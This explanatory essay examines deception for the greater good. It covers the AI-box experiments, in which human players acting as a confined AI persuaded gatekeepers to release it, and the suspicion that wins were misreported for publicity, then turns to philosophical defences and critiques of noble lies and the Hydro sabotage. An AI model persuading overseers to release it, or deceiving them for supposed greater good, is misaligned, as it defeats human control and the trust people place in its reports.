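# Deception for the greater good, promises under high stakes, and trust in reported AI safety results

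## The AI-box experiment and the suspicion it raised

Deception for the greater good is deception by someone who thinks its benefits outweigh whatever is wrong with it. For example, a doctor might give a frightened patient a better prognosis than the facts support. The problem is more acute in AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, because some people in it believe that humanity's survival may depend on what they do. A person with that belief may have a reason to conceal or misreport what happened in an experiment or an accident. Anyone who realizes this has a reason to doubt that person's reports and promises, even the honest ones. This raises the questions of whether a large enough benefit can ever justify deceiving people, and how anyone could tell whether a person who thinks it can is telling the truth.

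Some terms need defining first. Suppose a company runs a hundred trials of a new AI model and the model cheats in ten of them. Lying is saying something one believes is false to make someone else believe it, as when the company's spokesman tells a reporter that the model never cheated. Misleading is causing a false belief through true but selective or slanted statements, as when the spokesman describes only the first fifty trials, in which the model didn't cheat. Withholding is not telling something. It is declared if the company announces that it ran the trials and will keep the results to itself, and concealed if nobody outside the company knows there is anything to ask about. Misreporting is giving a false or distorted account of an event or an experimental result, as when the company publishes a table listing two cases of cheating instead of ten. A credible commitment is a promise that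 others have good reason to expect the promiser to keep even when keeping it is against the promiser's interests. If the company promises to hold back any model that cheats, the promise becomes more credible once the company signs a contract to forfeit a large sum if it breaks it.

The AI-box experiment, a role-play from 2002, is an early case in which people in this field published a surprising result, said they would withhold the evidence, and found that some readers did not believe them.

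### The claim and the rules

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), kept meeting people who thought a dangerous AI would be easy to contain. They proposed running it on sealed hardware with a single communications channel to its programmers, who would let it out only when they were convinced it was safe. Yudkowsky replied that an AI much more intelligent than a human would talk the programmers into releasing it. People usually answered that a person can always say no.

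So Yudkowsky proposed a test, which he describes on his page about the game. He would play the AI, and the doubter would play the gatekeeper, who decides whether to release it. They would talk in a private text chat for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper could resolve in advance, as firmly as he liked, to refuse. If the AI was still in the box at the end, Yudkowsky would pay him $10.

Yudkowsky (2002) announced the full rules in *AI-Box Experiments*, a message to a mailing list on 6 July, after he had already played twice. Before those two games, the players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky's page adds that he had voluntarily followed the AI player's half of the rules in both games, and that he wished he had thought to specify the gatekeeper's half.

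Under the written rules, the AI player may promise or threaten anything within the story but may not use real-world inducements, such as offering the gatekeeper $100 after the game, getting a friend to offer it, or hiring thugs. The only material stake is the sum the AI player owes if he fails. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking him into typing the release does not count. He must keep talking until the time is up, but he may resist by any means he likes, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character. The AI player may lie throughout, and if he telephones the gatekeeper to vouch for his own honesty, the gatekeeper should treat the call as possibly another tactic. When the players disagree about what the rules mean, the gatekeeper decides.

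The last important rule is that neither player may ever reveal anything about the conversation except its outcome, unless both consent. This secrecy is openly declared, and Yudkowsky gave two reasons for it. Players need not worry about being embarrassed by the AI player's trickery or the gatekeeper's obstinacy, and onlookers cannot read a transcript and decide that they would have held out. Yudkowsky repeated the second reason on the mailing list on 9 July 2002, when a member asked to see the conversations. He said that believers in boxing would find it harder to convince themselves that it could not happen to them as long as they did not know what had happened to the gatekeeper.

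The argument for secrecy has some merit. A transcript shows one line of argument fitted to one person, and a reader who feels immune to it may wrongly conclude that he is immune to all of them. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) gave an account of a game that the AI player won. The most popular comment recalled Yudkowsky's prediction and then fulfilled it by declaring that the commenter would never have done what that gatekeeper did. But the account also let him see what the gatekeeper had given in to and judge whether a person seriously worried about a dangerous AI would have done the same, which the secrecy rule prevents.

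### The record

Yudkowsky won the first game, against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake. He won the second, against David McFadzean, with $20 at stake. That game took place in the first days of July 2002, since the message of 6 July already lists it. Both gatekeepers lost a trivial sum by releasing the AI.

For the later games, people offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars, $5,000 in one case, if he could talk his way out. He accepted three challenges after checking that the challengers could afford to lose. By October 2008 he had reported winning the first and losing the next two. Carl Shulman was the gatekeeper who released him, while Russell Wallace and a player known as D. Alex did not. Yudkowsky then stopped, saying that he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose, and that he was practising abilities he did not think he should be practising.

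Gatekeepers therefore released the AI in three of the five games, and in both of the others the gatekeeper stood to lose real money. Some readers concluded that gatekeepers give in only when they have little to lose. Shulman's account of his own game lends this some support. He later wrote that he had intended to be indifferent to the money because he was interested in Yudkowsky's methods, and that he doubted Yudkowsky could win against anyone with a meaningful motive outside the game. But each of the five games had a different gatekeeper, so one cannot separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of the person playing.

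### How the suspicion works

The public evidence for a release is a message from the gatekeeper saying that it happened. A gatekeeper who spends an evening on this game probably cares about the dangers of AI, or may come to care during the two-hour conversation. He knows that if he reports letting the AI out, some onlookers will take the danger more seriously, and in his view that might help save the world. He therefore has a reason to report a release even if nothing in the story persuaded him. The AI player has the same reason to want that report. Since the rules keep the conversation secret, nobody else can check whether it is true.

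This could happen in two morally different ways. The gatekeeper might never release the AI but agree to say that he did, which is lying. Or he might type the words that release it, but do so for the publicity. His report would then be true but misleading, because the audience will assume he gave in to something a real AI could have used on a real guard.

In a 2008 comment on Yudkowsky's account of the games, Ron Garret suggested that the AI player might have bribed the gatekeeper, sending $500 on the spot and promising another $500 if the gatekeeper reported letting the AI out. Garret thought this was by far the more probable explanation, since outsiders had only the players' word for what happened, and he added that the history of pseudo-science is full of hoaxes.

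Invented numbers can illustrate the reasoning behind his "more probable". Suppose that before the game, a reader puts the chance of a genuine release at 1 in 100 and the chance of a false report of a release at 1 in 50. Once a release is reported, only those two possibilities remain, and the false report is twice as likely. Yudkowsky aimed the experiment at people who were certain that no gatekeeper would ever give in. But the more certain such a person was, the smaller the first number, and the better his grounds for disbelieving the report. Other readers defended the reports as better than ordinary anecdote because the players had announced the games before anyone knew the results. Announcing a game in advance does stop a player from publishing his wins and hiding his losses, but it doesn't protect against two players who have agreed on what to say.

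Yudkowsky had faced a version of the objection at the start. On 7 July 2002 Michael Wiik, a member of the mailing list, asked what the game would prove if the AI player lied, and pointed out that the player's agreement to the rules could be the first lie. Yudkowsky answered that the AI player could not cheat alone, because the gatekeeper has the final say on what breaks the rules and must send the message announcing the release. If the AI player can get the gatekeeper's consent to a breach, he wrote, "that shows something in itself." This answers the objection well enough if only the AI player is dishonest. It does not answer the suspicion that both players wanted the same result reported, because the gatekeeper would then consent to the breach anyway.

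### Would the appeal to publicity break the rules?

Readers of the 2008 account argued about this. One had guessed that Yudkowsky won by telling the gatekeeper that publicising the AI's release would warn future AI developers. Another objected that the rules forbid such real-world considerations, and that this one broke the fiction the game depends on. A further complaint was that a real confined AI could not use this appeal, because its guard would have no experiment to publicise.

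On the other side, Silas Barta, who had made the same guess, held that the appeal was just the sort of unanticipated argument the game was meant to test for, and Garret agreed that it fit both the letter and the spirit of the rules. Their allies took the ban to cover bribes and threats. The gatekeeper's choice does affect public opinion once the result is published, but the AI player does not provide that effect as payment. The gatekeeper, at least, also has explicit permission to step out of character.

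The rule's wording does not settle whether the appeal was legal. "Real-world considerations" is a broad phrase, but Yudkowsky's examples are all payments or violence, and the rule's last sentence refers to material stakes. The gatekeeper also decides disputed points, and the AI player may try to persuade him on them. A gatekeeper persuaded by the appeal could therefore also have ruled it legal, and no outsider would have known that the question had come up.

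A better reply to the suspicion is that a gatekeeper who thought boxing was a sound safety measure would have had little reason to spread the false impression that it fails. Yudkowsky's stated policy in 2002 was to play only against people who advocated boxing and who said they could not imagine how even a superhuman AI would persuade them. The reply has some force for the first two games but much less for the next three, because Yudkowsky said those challengers seemed more curious than convinced.

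The players' accounts of their own games do little to resolve the suspicion. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he had used no clever trick, had not bribed the other player or otherwise violated the spirit of the experiment, and had "just" done it the hard way. One reader remarked that he would say so whether or not it was true. Wallace testified that there had been no cheap tricks and that both players had followed the spirit as well as the letter of the rules. But Wallace had kept the AI in the box, so his testimony does not cover a game in which it was released. Garret wondered how anyone could know that Wallace was a real person rather than Yudkowsky's invention. He then signed up to play the AI himself and lost.

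Shulman's remarks are more useful because he did release the AI. His stated motive was curiosity about the methods, which is not the suspected motive. It also does not quite fit Yudkowsky's purpose, which was to show that a person determined to refuse could change his mind.

By 2011, sceptics had moved from doubting the game to doubting Yudkowsky himself. When a sceptical reader posted *About the AI-Box experiment* (2011) on LessWrong, the web forum Yudkowsky founded, someone replied that Yudkowsky had assured everyone he played fair. One commenter answered that such assurances were the whole problem, there and elsewhere, because Yudkowsky had also assured everyone that his institute worked for the benefit of humanity and that he was honest. Another, called Miller, did not believe Yudkowsky had used a gimmick, but thought he would lie if he considered lying "net beneficial to the future."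 FAWS replied that Yudkowsky at least claimed he would not, and cited his essay *Prices or Bindings?* (October 2008), which argues that if someone is known to be willing to lie to save the world, nobody can trust them when the world is known to be at stake.

FAWS's "at least claims" is careful wording, since one would expect Yudkowsky to make the denial whether or not Miller is right about him. The exchange contains no evidence that Yudkowsky lied about anything. Miller inferred a willingness to lie from what he took to be Yudkowsky's values, and nothing in a game with secret transcripts could have shown him to be mistaken.

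### Later games, and a proposal for a log reader

Other people went on playing, and some tried to make their results easier to believe. Hal Finney had made an early suggestion in 2002 that third parties question the gatekeeper in public beforehand, to show how firmly he meant to refuse. Yudkowsky promised to suggest this the next time he set up the experiment. Public questioning would help show that the gatekeeper began as a real doubter, but it would not reveal what happened during the two hours of the experiment.

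The most careful attempt was by a LessWrong member who wrote as Tuxedage. Tuxedage lost a game as the AI in January 2013, and that September reported two more in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. In one, Tuxedage was the gatekeeper, and the AI player conceded after an hour and twenty minutes. In the other, Tuxedage played the AI against a member called SoundLogic, who let the AI out even though this meant paying $40 on top of the $20 he had paid for the game.

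Tuxedage foresaw that readers would suspect collusion and listed reasons against it. The players had not known each other. SoundLogic had been a gatekeeper before and had never lost. The proceeds went to MIRI, so nobody could say Tuxedage had quietly returned the money. MixedNuts, the gatekeeper in Tuxedage's previous game, read the logs and publicly confirmed that the players had followed the rules.

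These steps address only some forms of the suspicion. A donation rules out a refund, but MIRI works on the dangers of AI, and a gatekeeper who would lie to draw attention to those dangers might not count money given to MIRI as a loss. A player had chosen MixedNuts, who belonged to the same community, and Tuxedage called him only a "sorta independent authority." Still, a false report would now have required three people to cooperate, and the third had put his name to a checkable statement. When SoundLogic was later asked whether he stood by his decision to release the AI, he thought about it for a while and said that he did not. Someone who had staged a release to impress the public would have had little reason to add that. Readers offered money for the full conversation, but Tuxedage refused, saying that another game would probably cost less than the logs.

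The suspicion returned in full in early 2024 with datawitch's *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, which describes a game against a player called Ra, who had proposed it and was sure of winning. datawitch had thought it impossible to lose to anyone short of a superintelligence, but released the AI after a conversation that ran well past the two hours. datawitch openly lists the game's departures from the official rules. No money was at stake, the players lived together but played from separate rooms, and they had not announced the game on the forum in advance, though datawitch had told a few friends.

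One commenter replied that under the secrecy rule, such a report is rather weak evidence that the gatekeeper released the AI. In every published win, he wrote, the gatekeeper may have only agreed to pretend, either for a bribe or because the benefit of warning others outweighed the damage to a reputation for strong-mindedness. He proposed a compromise in which, with both players' consent, a third party whom the public trusts would read the logs and report only the answers to a few questions. These would include whether the AI player bribed the gatekeeper with something outside the game, and whether the gatekeeper gave in to spread the word about AI safety. The third party would answer each question with yes, no, or something in between, and the conversation would stay private.

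Privacy affects how people play the game. One of the two players said that the conversation contained many things unfit for posting, and that it would have gone differently if they hadn't expected it to stay between them. Another commenter added that a gatekeeper who expects publication has a strong incentive to refuse, to avoid becoming known as the one who fell for it. Publishing every log would therefore change what the game measures, while using a log reader would avoid most of that effect.

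Such a reader could find a bribe that the players arranged in the chat, but not one they arranged elsewhere. He could also miss that a gatekeeper gave in for publicity, since the gatekeeper may never have typed anything about it. The log itself might be fake, a possibility a commenter had raised in the 2011 discussion. Still, the players have an interest in the result, and the proposal would let people trust someone who could be chosen for having none. MixedNuts had already done part of this job in 2013, but Tuxedage chose him, and he certified only that the game had followed the rules and did not address motive.

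Some of datawitch's readers preferred to make a false report cost more. One offered to play the gatekeeper at ten-to-one odds, staking at least $10,000 against $1,000, with a respected forum member as referee. He predicted that nobody would accept. A second reader offered similar terms. A gatekeeper who loses $10,000 by saying "I let it out" is much easier to believe than one who gives up $10, provided the money is actually paid.

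### What true reports would establish

If all these reports are accurate, and each gatekeeper released the AI because of something said in the conversation, then the results refute the claim Yudkowsky set out to refute, that nothing typed on a screen could make such people open the box. Some who had said this about themselves opened it within hours, for an opponent who was only human. One genuine case is enough to refute the claim, and is also a reason to give little weight to anyone's confident prediction about his own firmness.

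The game is in some ways harder and in some ways easier for the AI than real confinement would be, so it does not settle whether a real AI could talk its way out. The AI player is not a superintelligence, has a few hours where a real AI might have months, and can win only if the gatekeeper chooses to release it. Given these handicaps, datawitch took the wins as weak evidence that a superintelligence would succeed. But the gatekeeper also knows throughout that he is not releasing anything real. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* argues that if the authorities actually locked Yudkowsky up, say for tax evasion, hardly anyone would expect him to talk his way out within a few hours. Nobody knows how large either difference is, and the secrecy rule makes it harder to find out, because judging whether a method would work on a real guard requires knowing the method. Shulman,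 who had opened the box himself, continued to support confinement as a precaution that takes few resources and could help, and thought the game provided only a bit of evidence.

The outcomes don't establish a win rate either. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* puts the AI's share of wins at about half, while Tuxedage wrote in 2013 that such wins were the exception among a great many games. Neither had a full count. Tuxedage played twice more before the end of September 2013 and lost both games. Under datawitch's post, one gatekeeper mentioned having won a game without reporting it because the result had seemed so predictable, and wondered how many others had done the same. The published transcripts may be biased the other way, since gatekeepers who hold out seem more willing to publish; *AI Box Log*, for example, records a game in which the AI stayed in the box. Yudkowsky's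 page calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence," which is about right even if every report is true.

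## The case that a large enough benefit justifies deception

Miller, the commenter who thought Yudkowsky would lie for the good of the future, was attributing to him a way of thinking that some moral philosophers defend. According to act consequentialism, an act is right if its results are at least as good as those of any alternative. Nobody knows all the results in advance, so in practice people weight each possible outcome by its probability and pick the act with the best expected results. Utilitarianism, the best-known version, measures results by the happiness and suffering they contain.

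A consequentialist can object to most lies, but only because of their effects. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, gave two utilitarian grounds for the rule against falsehood. A lie harms the person it misleads, and it weakens people's confidence in each other's statements. If a lie does neither, or does enough good to outweigh both, utilitarianism has no separate rule against it. Sidgwick's example is a man who answers falsely when someone asks how he voted in a secret ballot. The questioner has no business knowing, so misleading him does no harm. And if people stop believing what anyone says about his vote, that loss of confidence helps keep the ballot secret.

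### Sidgwick on acting in secret

The utilitarian who defends the voter's lie is proposing a more complicated rule about truth-telling, not an exception to a rule. Sidgwick pointed out that if the reasons for lying are good for one voter, they are good for all voters, so the utilitarian would be glad to see everyone follow the more complicated rule.

A harder case is a lie that does good only because few people tell similar ones. An army marching over a bridge may break it, but that is no reason for a single traveller to stay off. Similarly, one person's lie might do some good while everyone else's honesty preserves trust. Immanuel Kant held that a right act must rest on a principle one could will everybody to follow, which seems to rule out such a lie. Sidgwick answered that the principle can include the condition that few people will imitate the act. People commonly reason this way about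 celibacy. Humanity would die out if everyone chose it, yet nobody blames a person who stays single, because enough others want children.

Sidgwick also saw that this comparison fails in one respect. People go on wanting children even when everybody agrees that celibacy is permissible, but their reluctance to lie depends on their belief that lying is wrong, and it would fade if everyone came to think lying was fine. The liar's exemption therefore works only while most people don't know about it or don't accept it.

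This led Sidgwick to what philosophers now call esoteric morality, the view that an act may be right if done in secret although it would be wrong to recommend it openly. He held that a utilitarian may sometimes be right to do, and privately advise, what he should not advocate in public. A utilitarian may also teach one group what he should not teach another, and do in comparative secrecy what he should not do in full view. If he can count on perfect secrecy, he may even do what he should not recommend to anyone. Sidgwick added that utilitarians should keep this doctrine quiet too.

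Consequentialism implies that a large enough benefit justifies deception. Hooker's *Publicity in morality* (2010) explains that recommending, blaming and punishing are also acts, and that the consequentialist judges each of them by its own results. The best act may therefore be one that it would be wrong to recommend. Cholbi's *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality* (2020) defines a theory as esoteric if its truth would give some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it.

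Sidgwick thought that a large benefit very rarely justifies deception. He argued that a conscientious person can seldom be sure that approving a breach of a useful rule won't do more harm than good, and that people who hide what they do usually weaken their own habit of telling the truth. He also thought the problem would disappear in a society of enlightened utilitarians, because no liar there could expect others in the same position to act differently.

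### The modern defence

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick against a century of critics in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). Their Polish version of the paper, *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), gives an example for each of Sidgwick's four steps.

In the first example, consequentialists believe that well-off people should give the poor everything they can spare. If they say so, most listeners will give nothing, and some will become cynical about morality. If they ask for 10 per cent of income, many will pay and the poor will get more. So they should publicly advocate 10 per cent, give more themselves, and privately tell the truth to the few people who could live up to it. In the second example, an officer trains a select few in harsh interrogation methods for extreme emergencies, while ordering soldiers he trusts less to treat all prisoners humanely.

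In the third, a soldier has deserted, for which the mandatory sentence is life imprisonment, and begs his general for mercy because he has two small children. Only one or two trusted people know. If it became common knowledge that fathers could desert unpunished, the army would fight much less well. The general therefore gives the man duties behind the lines, has the records destroyed and orders everyone who knows to keep quiet, so the children keep their father and the army is not weakened.

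In the last and most extreme example, a surgeon could let a patient die during a difficult brain operation and use the organs to save four others without anyone suspecting. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that killing the patient would be right if secrecy were certain and success did not tempt the surgeon to try it again in riskier conditions. They add that real surgeons never have such certainty, so it is probably better to tell doctors, even in private, never to consider it.

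The examples also involve different kinds of deception. Campaigners who ask for 10 per cent withhold their real opinion, while the surgeon would have to misreport a killing as a failed operation. In an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, which *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited* reprints in part, Singer agreed that asking for 10 per cent would be esoteric morality if the lower figure raised more money. But he said that campaigners should admit the reason to anyone who challenged the figure, which makes this a fairly mild form of the doctrine.

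Some critics hold that people must be able to state a moral justification publicly. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that this requirement settles by definition a question that needs an argument. Their exchange with Brad Hooker, a rule consequentialist, matters more for anyone who thinks a catastrophe is coming. Hooker thinks people should follow the code whose general acceptance would have the best results, and he rejects Sidgwick's double standard even where it would do more good. But his code also lets people break its other rules to prevent disaster.

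De Lazari-Radek and Singer test this exception with a story about a country whose soldiers are not intelligent enough to judge when a position is hopeless. The country can defend itself only if they all obey the rule "stay at your post unless ordered to retreat". One brilliant soldier correctly sees that resistance is useless and runs away. A television crew asks him why. If he answers honestly, the others will start judging for themselves and the defence will collapse, so the rule about preventing disaster seems to require him to lie. The story is far-fetched, but it shows that someone can reject deception for ordinary gains and still have to accept it when the alternative is a catastrophe.

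### Williams's objection

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. He had in mind officials who teach the local people simple moral rules, break those rules when they think it is for the best, and hide this so that the locals keep obeying. The objection is partly to the officials' arrogance and partly to the division of society into people who know the real morality and the people they manage.

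Singer replied to Walker that the colonial attitude is objectionable but not an inherent part of esoteric morality. A person can think a particular breach should stay secret without thinking that their nation or class is wiser than others. The example of the general supports Singer, because the general needs only a file he can destroy, not superior wisdom. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also ask anyone who acts in secret to consider whether they would accept others secretly doing the same in relevantly similar circumstances.

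This answers the charge of arrogance better than the charge of managing people. De Lazari-Radek and Singer list, among the main tenets of esoteric morality, that some people know better than others what it is right to do, or can better absorb it. Even a modest general is deciding for people who can't object because they don't know they are being deceived. An AI company that hid a frightening test result because it thought the public would overreact would be in much the same position as the governor, whatever it thought of the public's intelligence.

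### When a lie pays

Suppose a lie does 100 units of good, but does 1,000 units of harm through lost trust if people find out. If the chance of exposure is p, the expected result is 100 − 1,000p, which is positive only when p is below 10 per cent. If the lie instead does 10,000 units of good and the harm from exposure stays at 1,000, the result is positive even when exposure is certain, with a net gain of 9,000. The simplest version of the case for lying to save the world is that the benefit is so much larger than the loss of trust that the risk of being found out hardly matters.

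Two refinements make lying a little less attractive. The first sum assumes that the gain survives exposure, but a faked result in the AI-box experiment, for example, would persuade nobody once people knew it was fake. If exposure wipes out the gain, the 100-unit lie is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below about 9 per cent, and the 10,000-unit lie only if it is below about 91 per cent. Sidgwick also worried that lying weakens habits of truthfulness, a loss that would occur even if nobody found out. If that loss is 50 units, the 100-unit lie is worthwhile only below 5 per cent, even when its gain survives exposure.

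The argument depends most on the assumption that the harm from lost trust stays the same while the stakes rise a hundredfold. Trust is worth more when more depends on it. If the harm is always ten times the gain, a lie that gains 10,000 does 100,000 of harm when exposed. The lie is then justified only if the chance of exposure is below 10 per cent, as before, however high the stakes go. If the harm grows with the square of the gain, higher stakes make lying harder to justify, because the same lie does 10 million of harm and the chance of exposure must be below 0.1 per cent.

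A defender of lying might answer that trust will be worth nothing if everyone is dead. This would be a good answer if a single lie decided whether humanity survived. More often a lie would only shift the odds. Suppose it raises the chance of survival by one percentage point, and exposure would lower it by ten points because nobody would believe the next warning. The lie then pays only if the chance of exposure is below 10 per cent, no matter how much survival is worth, since the value of survival multiplies the gain and the loss equally. To get the more permissive result, the defender has to show that the trust at risk has little to do with the catastrophe. That may be true of a lie to a stranger one will never meet again. It is much less likely of a lie by an AI safety researcher about AI safety. (All these sums also assume that people believe the liar in the first place, which D. H. Hodgson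 doubted they would if they knew him to be a consequentialist.)

### The sinking of the *Hydro*

On 20 February 1944, Norwegian resistance fighters sank the passenger ferry *Hydro* in Lake Tinn to keep its cargo of heavy water from reaching Germany. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and slows down neutrons, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium and produce plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. The Vemork plant in occupied Norway was the only place that made heavy water in large quantities, and the Allies had already attacked it several times.

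The saboteurs knew that sinking the ferry would probably kill their neighbours. According to PBS's *Hitler's Sunken Secret* (2005), they radioed London that they doubted the operation was worth the reprisals. The doubt came from Kjell Nielsen, the plant's transport engineer, according to a PBS note on the telegram. He thought the Germans would get too little useful heavy water from the shipment. London replied, without giving reasons, that it had considered the matter and that destroying the heavy water was very important.

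The night before the crossing, Knut Lier-Hansen kept watch while his companions planted a time bomb below deck. A guard found them and asked what they were doing. "I told him a lie," Lier-Hansen recalled in the film, adding that he had wondered whether he would have to kill the man. The guard felt sorry for them and agreed to ignore them as long as they told no one. He went off duty at six in the morning, and his replacement went down with the ferry. Hydro's *Solemn commemoration of familiar war event*, an account by the company that owned the plant, reports that 47 people were on board. Eighteen died, 14 Norwegians and four German soldiers.

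If one accepts the operation, the lie is easy to defend. Telling the truth would have made the plan depend on a stranger, and the other way to silence him was to kill him. Concealing the bomb from the passengers was far more serious, and whether it was justified depends on what sinking the ferry achieved.

The sabotage achieved much less than the Allies had hoped. For a film, PBS had a physicist test a barrel from the lake bed. It contained about 1.1 per cent heavy water, close to the 1 per cent on the shipping list, so the list appears to be largely reliable. The whole shipment, which was on its way to an experimental reactor, came to about half a ton of pure heavy water, while a reactor needed about five tons. The film concludes that the shipment had no military significance and that the saboteurs' doubts were justified.

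In *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues, 1995), the historian Ole Kristian Grimnes agrees about the bomb. Germany had given up on building one by the autumn of 1942, before the first attack on Vemork, because its scientists did not expect to finish in time for the war. But he thinks the attacks as a whole probably hampered the German reactor project. Kurt Diebner, who had worked on fission for German Army Ordnance, went further after the war and called the loss of Norwegian heavy water the main reason Germany never got a reactor running.

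Consequentialists judge a decision by what the people who made it could expect. The Allies could not observe German laboratories directly, but they had some evidence. Grimnes writes that from spring 1943 the British were coming to believe that the Germans no longer expected to have a bomb in time, but the British did not want to take any risks. In January 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, similarly agreed that a German atomic weapon was unlikely but would not treat that conclusion as final while any definite possibility remained.

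A simple calculation shows why the better news didn't change their minds. Suppose a German bomb would have killed 100,000 people. Leaving reprisals aside, sinking the ferry, which killed 18 people, was worth it if it had more than about a 1 in 5,500 chance of preventing that bomb. An analyst who thought the chance was 1 in 100 could have cut his estimate to 1 in 5,000 and still have given the same order. The order may well have been reasonable, given what officials in London knew. But when the feared harm is this large, almost any estimate of its probability will justify the act, so the person making the estimate has little incentive to get it right.

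### Enemies, the public and colleagues

The case for deception is strongest against an enemy. Hiding the bomb from the Germans resembles the voter's lie about his ballot, since misleading them was the purpose and they had no reason to expect candour. The resistance could have announced that it deceived the occupiers whenever it could and lost almost nothing by it. No esoteric morality is needed here. (Even enemies do need to believe each other about surrenders and truces, and a consequentialist has good reason not to lie about those.)

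The guard and the Norwegian passengers were members of the public that the resistance existed to serve. The arguments support deceiving that public only in narrow conditions, and the sinking of the *Hydro* met more of them than most cases would. The feared harm was immense, a warning would probably have wrecked the operation, and the secret had to last only until the ferry sank. After that, exposure could not bring the heavy water back. An institution that deceives its public for years to keep it calm or alarmed has to avoid exposure the whole time, and loses what it gained if the deception is discovered. Whether the saboteurs could have defended their silence to the families of the dead is a separate question that matters more to critics of consequentialism.

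The known record of such deceptions is poor. Walker suggested that American officials had played down masks early in the Covid pandemic to save supplies for medical staff, and that this cost them public trust. When Walker asked Singer for a noble lie that had worked, Singer could not think of one offhand and offered another failure, the invasion of Iraq, where he believes some of the planners knew there were no weapons of mass destruction. Walker noted that successful noble lies would tend to stay hidden, so the known cases are a biased sample. The success rate is therefore unknown, which makes it hard to justify relying on such a lie.

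Trust may suffer even without a lie, because a reader who knows that an author approves of esoteric morality has to wonder about every figure the author gives. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that Singer had softened his public demands on donors because stating what utilitarianism really requires puts people off. Caplan had already suspected this, and took the paper on secrecy as strong confirmation. Singer replied that he had not endorsed the 10 per cent figure for years, and that his book has a sliding scale that rises to a third of income for the very rich. He then said that the very rich ought to give more than that.

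These arguments are weakest for deceiving colleagues who rely on one's reports. A colleague usually wants the same outcome, so a false report tends to make his decisions worse even by the liar's own standards. The *Hydro* operation depended on honest reports within the resistance and to London. Nielsen passed on his doubts, the saboteurs relayed them, and London afterwards asked the saboteurs to make sure the barrels had not been dummies. If Nielsen had understated the shipment to spare his neighbours, or the saboteurs had exaggerated it to get permission, London would have weighed lives against a false figure.

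Act consequentialism doesn't forbid such a lie outright. It could be right if the liar had good evidence that his colleagues would do something disastrous with the truth. But he would need to be confident that his judgement was better than theirs on the question he was keeping them from examining. If the danger is that information will leak, a group can usually withhold it openly. Lier-Hansen said that he and his fellow resisters had no idea what heavy water was for. But they were aware of this gap in their knowledge, and could still ask London whether destroying the heavy water was worth the lives.

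## The case that people have a right not to be deceived

The families of the 14 Norwegians who died on the *Hydro* could have accepted the saboteurs' calculation and still had a complaint. The passengers boarded believing the ferry was safe, and people who knew otherwise let them board. Deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, can say that deceiving people wrongs them, whatever good comes of it. This view would protect the public from well-meaning deceivers as well as selfish ones, but it is hard to defend in cases where honesty would lead to deaths.

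### Kant and the murderer

Kant took the strictest position in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), where he defended the claim that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether the friend he is chasing is hiding in our house. The French writer Benjamin Constant had attacked a "German philosopher" for making this claim, though Kant had not yet published it. Constant thought that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others.

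The householder in the example cannot keep quiet because, as Timmermann (2025) explains in *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’*, the murderer threatens to kill him too unless he says yes or no. Kant grants that a false answer does not wrong the murderer, who has no right to force an answer, but he thinks it wrongs humanity in general. The liar does what he can to make people's statements unbelievable, and contracts depend on believing them. Kant concludes that even one exception would make the law of contract uncertain and useless.

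Kant objects to the principle that truthfulness may give way to other considerations. He was not predicting that one lie to a murderer would ruin contract law, and it wouldn't. Even so, his argument about contracts is weak, because people willingly sign them while believing that anyone would lie to a murderer. Timmermann calls the argument "woefully inadequate" and traces it to a pamphlet that the theologian Johann David Michaelis published in 1750.

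Kant also claims that a liar is responsible for results he could not foresee. Suppose the householder says that his friend is out, and the friend really has slipped out unnoticed. The murderer leaves, meets the friend in the street and kills him. Kant holds the householder responsible, even in court, because a truthful "yes" might have kept the murderer searching the house until the neighbours caught him. But if the truthful answer gets the friend killed, Kant calls the death an accident and does not blame the householder.

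The second half of this is hard to accept, since the householder knows what the murderer will do with a truthful answer. The first half makes more sense as Christine Korsgaard reads it in *The Right to Lie* (1986). Someone who tells the truth leaves the next decision to the listener, while a liar tries to settle it for them and so, in her words, "takes the world into his own hands." By this reasoning, a researcher who exaggerates a danger to get a law passed is responsible for whatever the law does, even if it drives the research to a country with fewer safeguards.

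### Korsgaard's exception

Korsgaard thinks the householder may lie, and she reaches this conclusion by comparing two of Kant's tests for right action. One asks whether a method would still achieve its purpose if everybody used it. Borrowing money on a false promise to repay fails, because lenders would stop believing such promises. But Korsgaard assumes that the murderer hides his purpose. Even if everyone lied to murderers, he would believe the householder's answer, because he thinks the householder does not know he is one. The lie therefore passes. (Alexander Pruss disputes this in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, arguing that Kant's first test rules out the lie as well.)

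The other test forbids treating people merely as means. Korsgaard takes this to rule out anything the other person could not possibly assent to, whether or not they would mind it. Every lie fails this test, because a lie deceives only someone who doesn't know it is a lie, so nobody can agree to it. If a lender sees through a borrower's false promise but gives him the money anyway because she wants him to have it, she has made a gift, and perhaps pretended to be fooled, but she has not accepted a false promise.

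Korsgaard proposes using the stricter test as the ideal for ordinary life and falling back on the looser one when following the ideal would make a person a tool of evil. The householder may then lie, and she thinks he should, both to help his friend and because he owes it to himself not to let a murderer exploit his honesty.

Timmermann objects to making the permission to lie depend on the murderer's deceit, since in the traditional story the murderer arrives openly, sword in hand. Korsgaard's reply is that the householder should refuse to answer an open murderer, but may lie in self-defence if the murderer uses force to get an answer.

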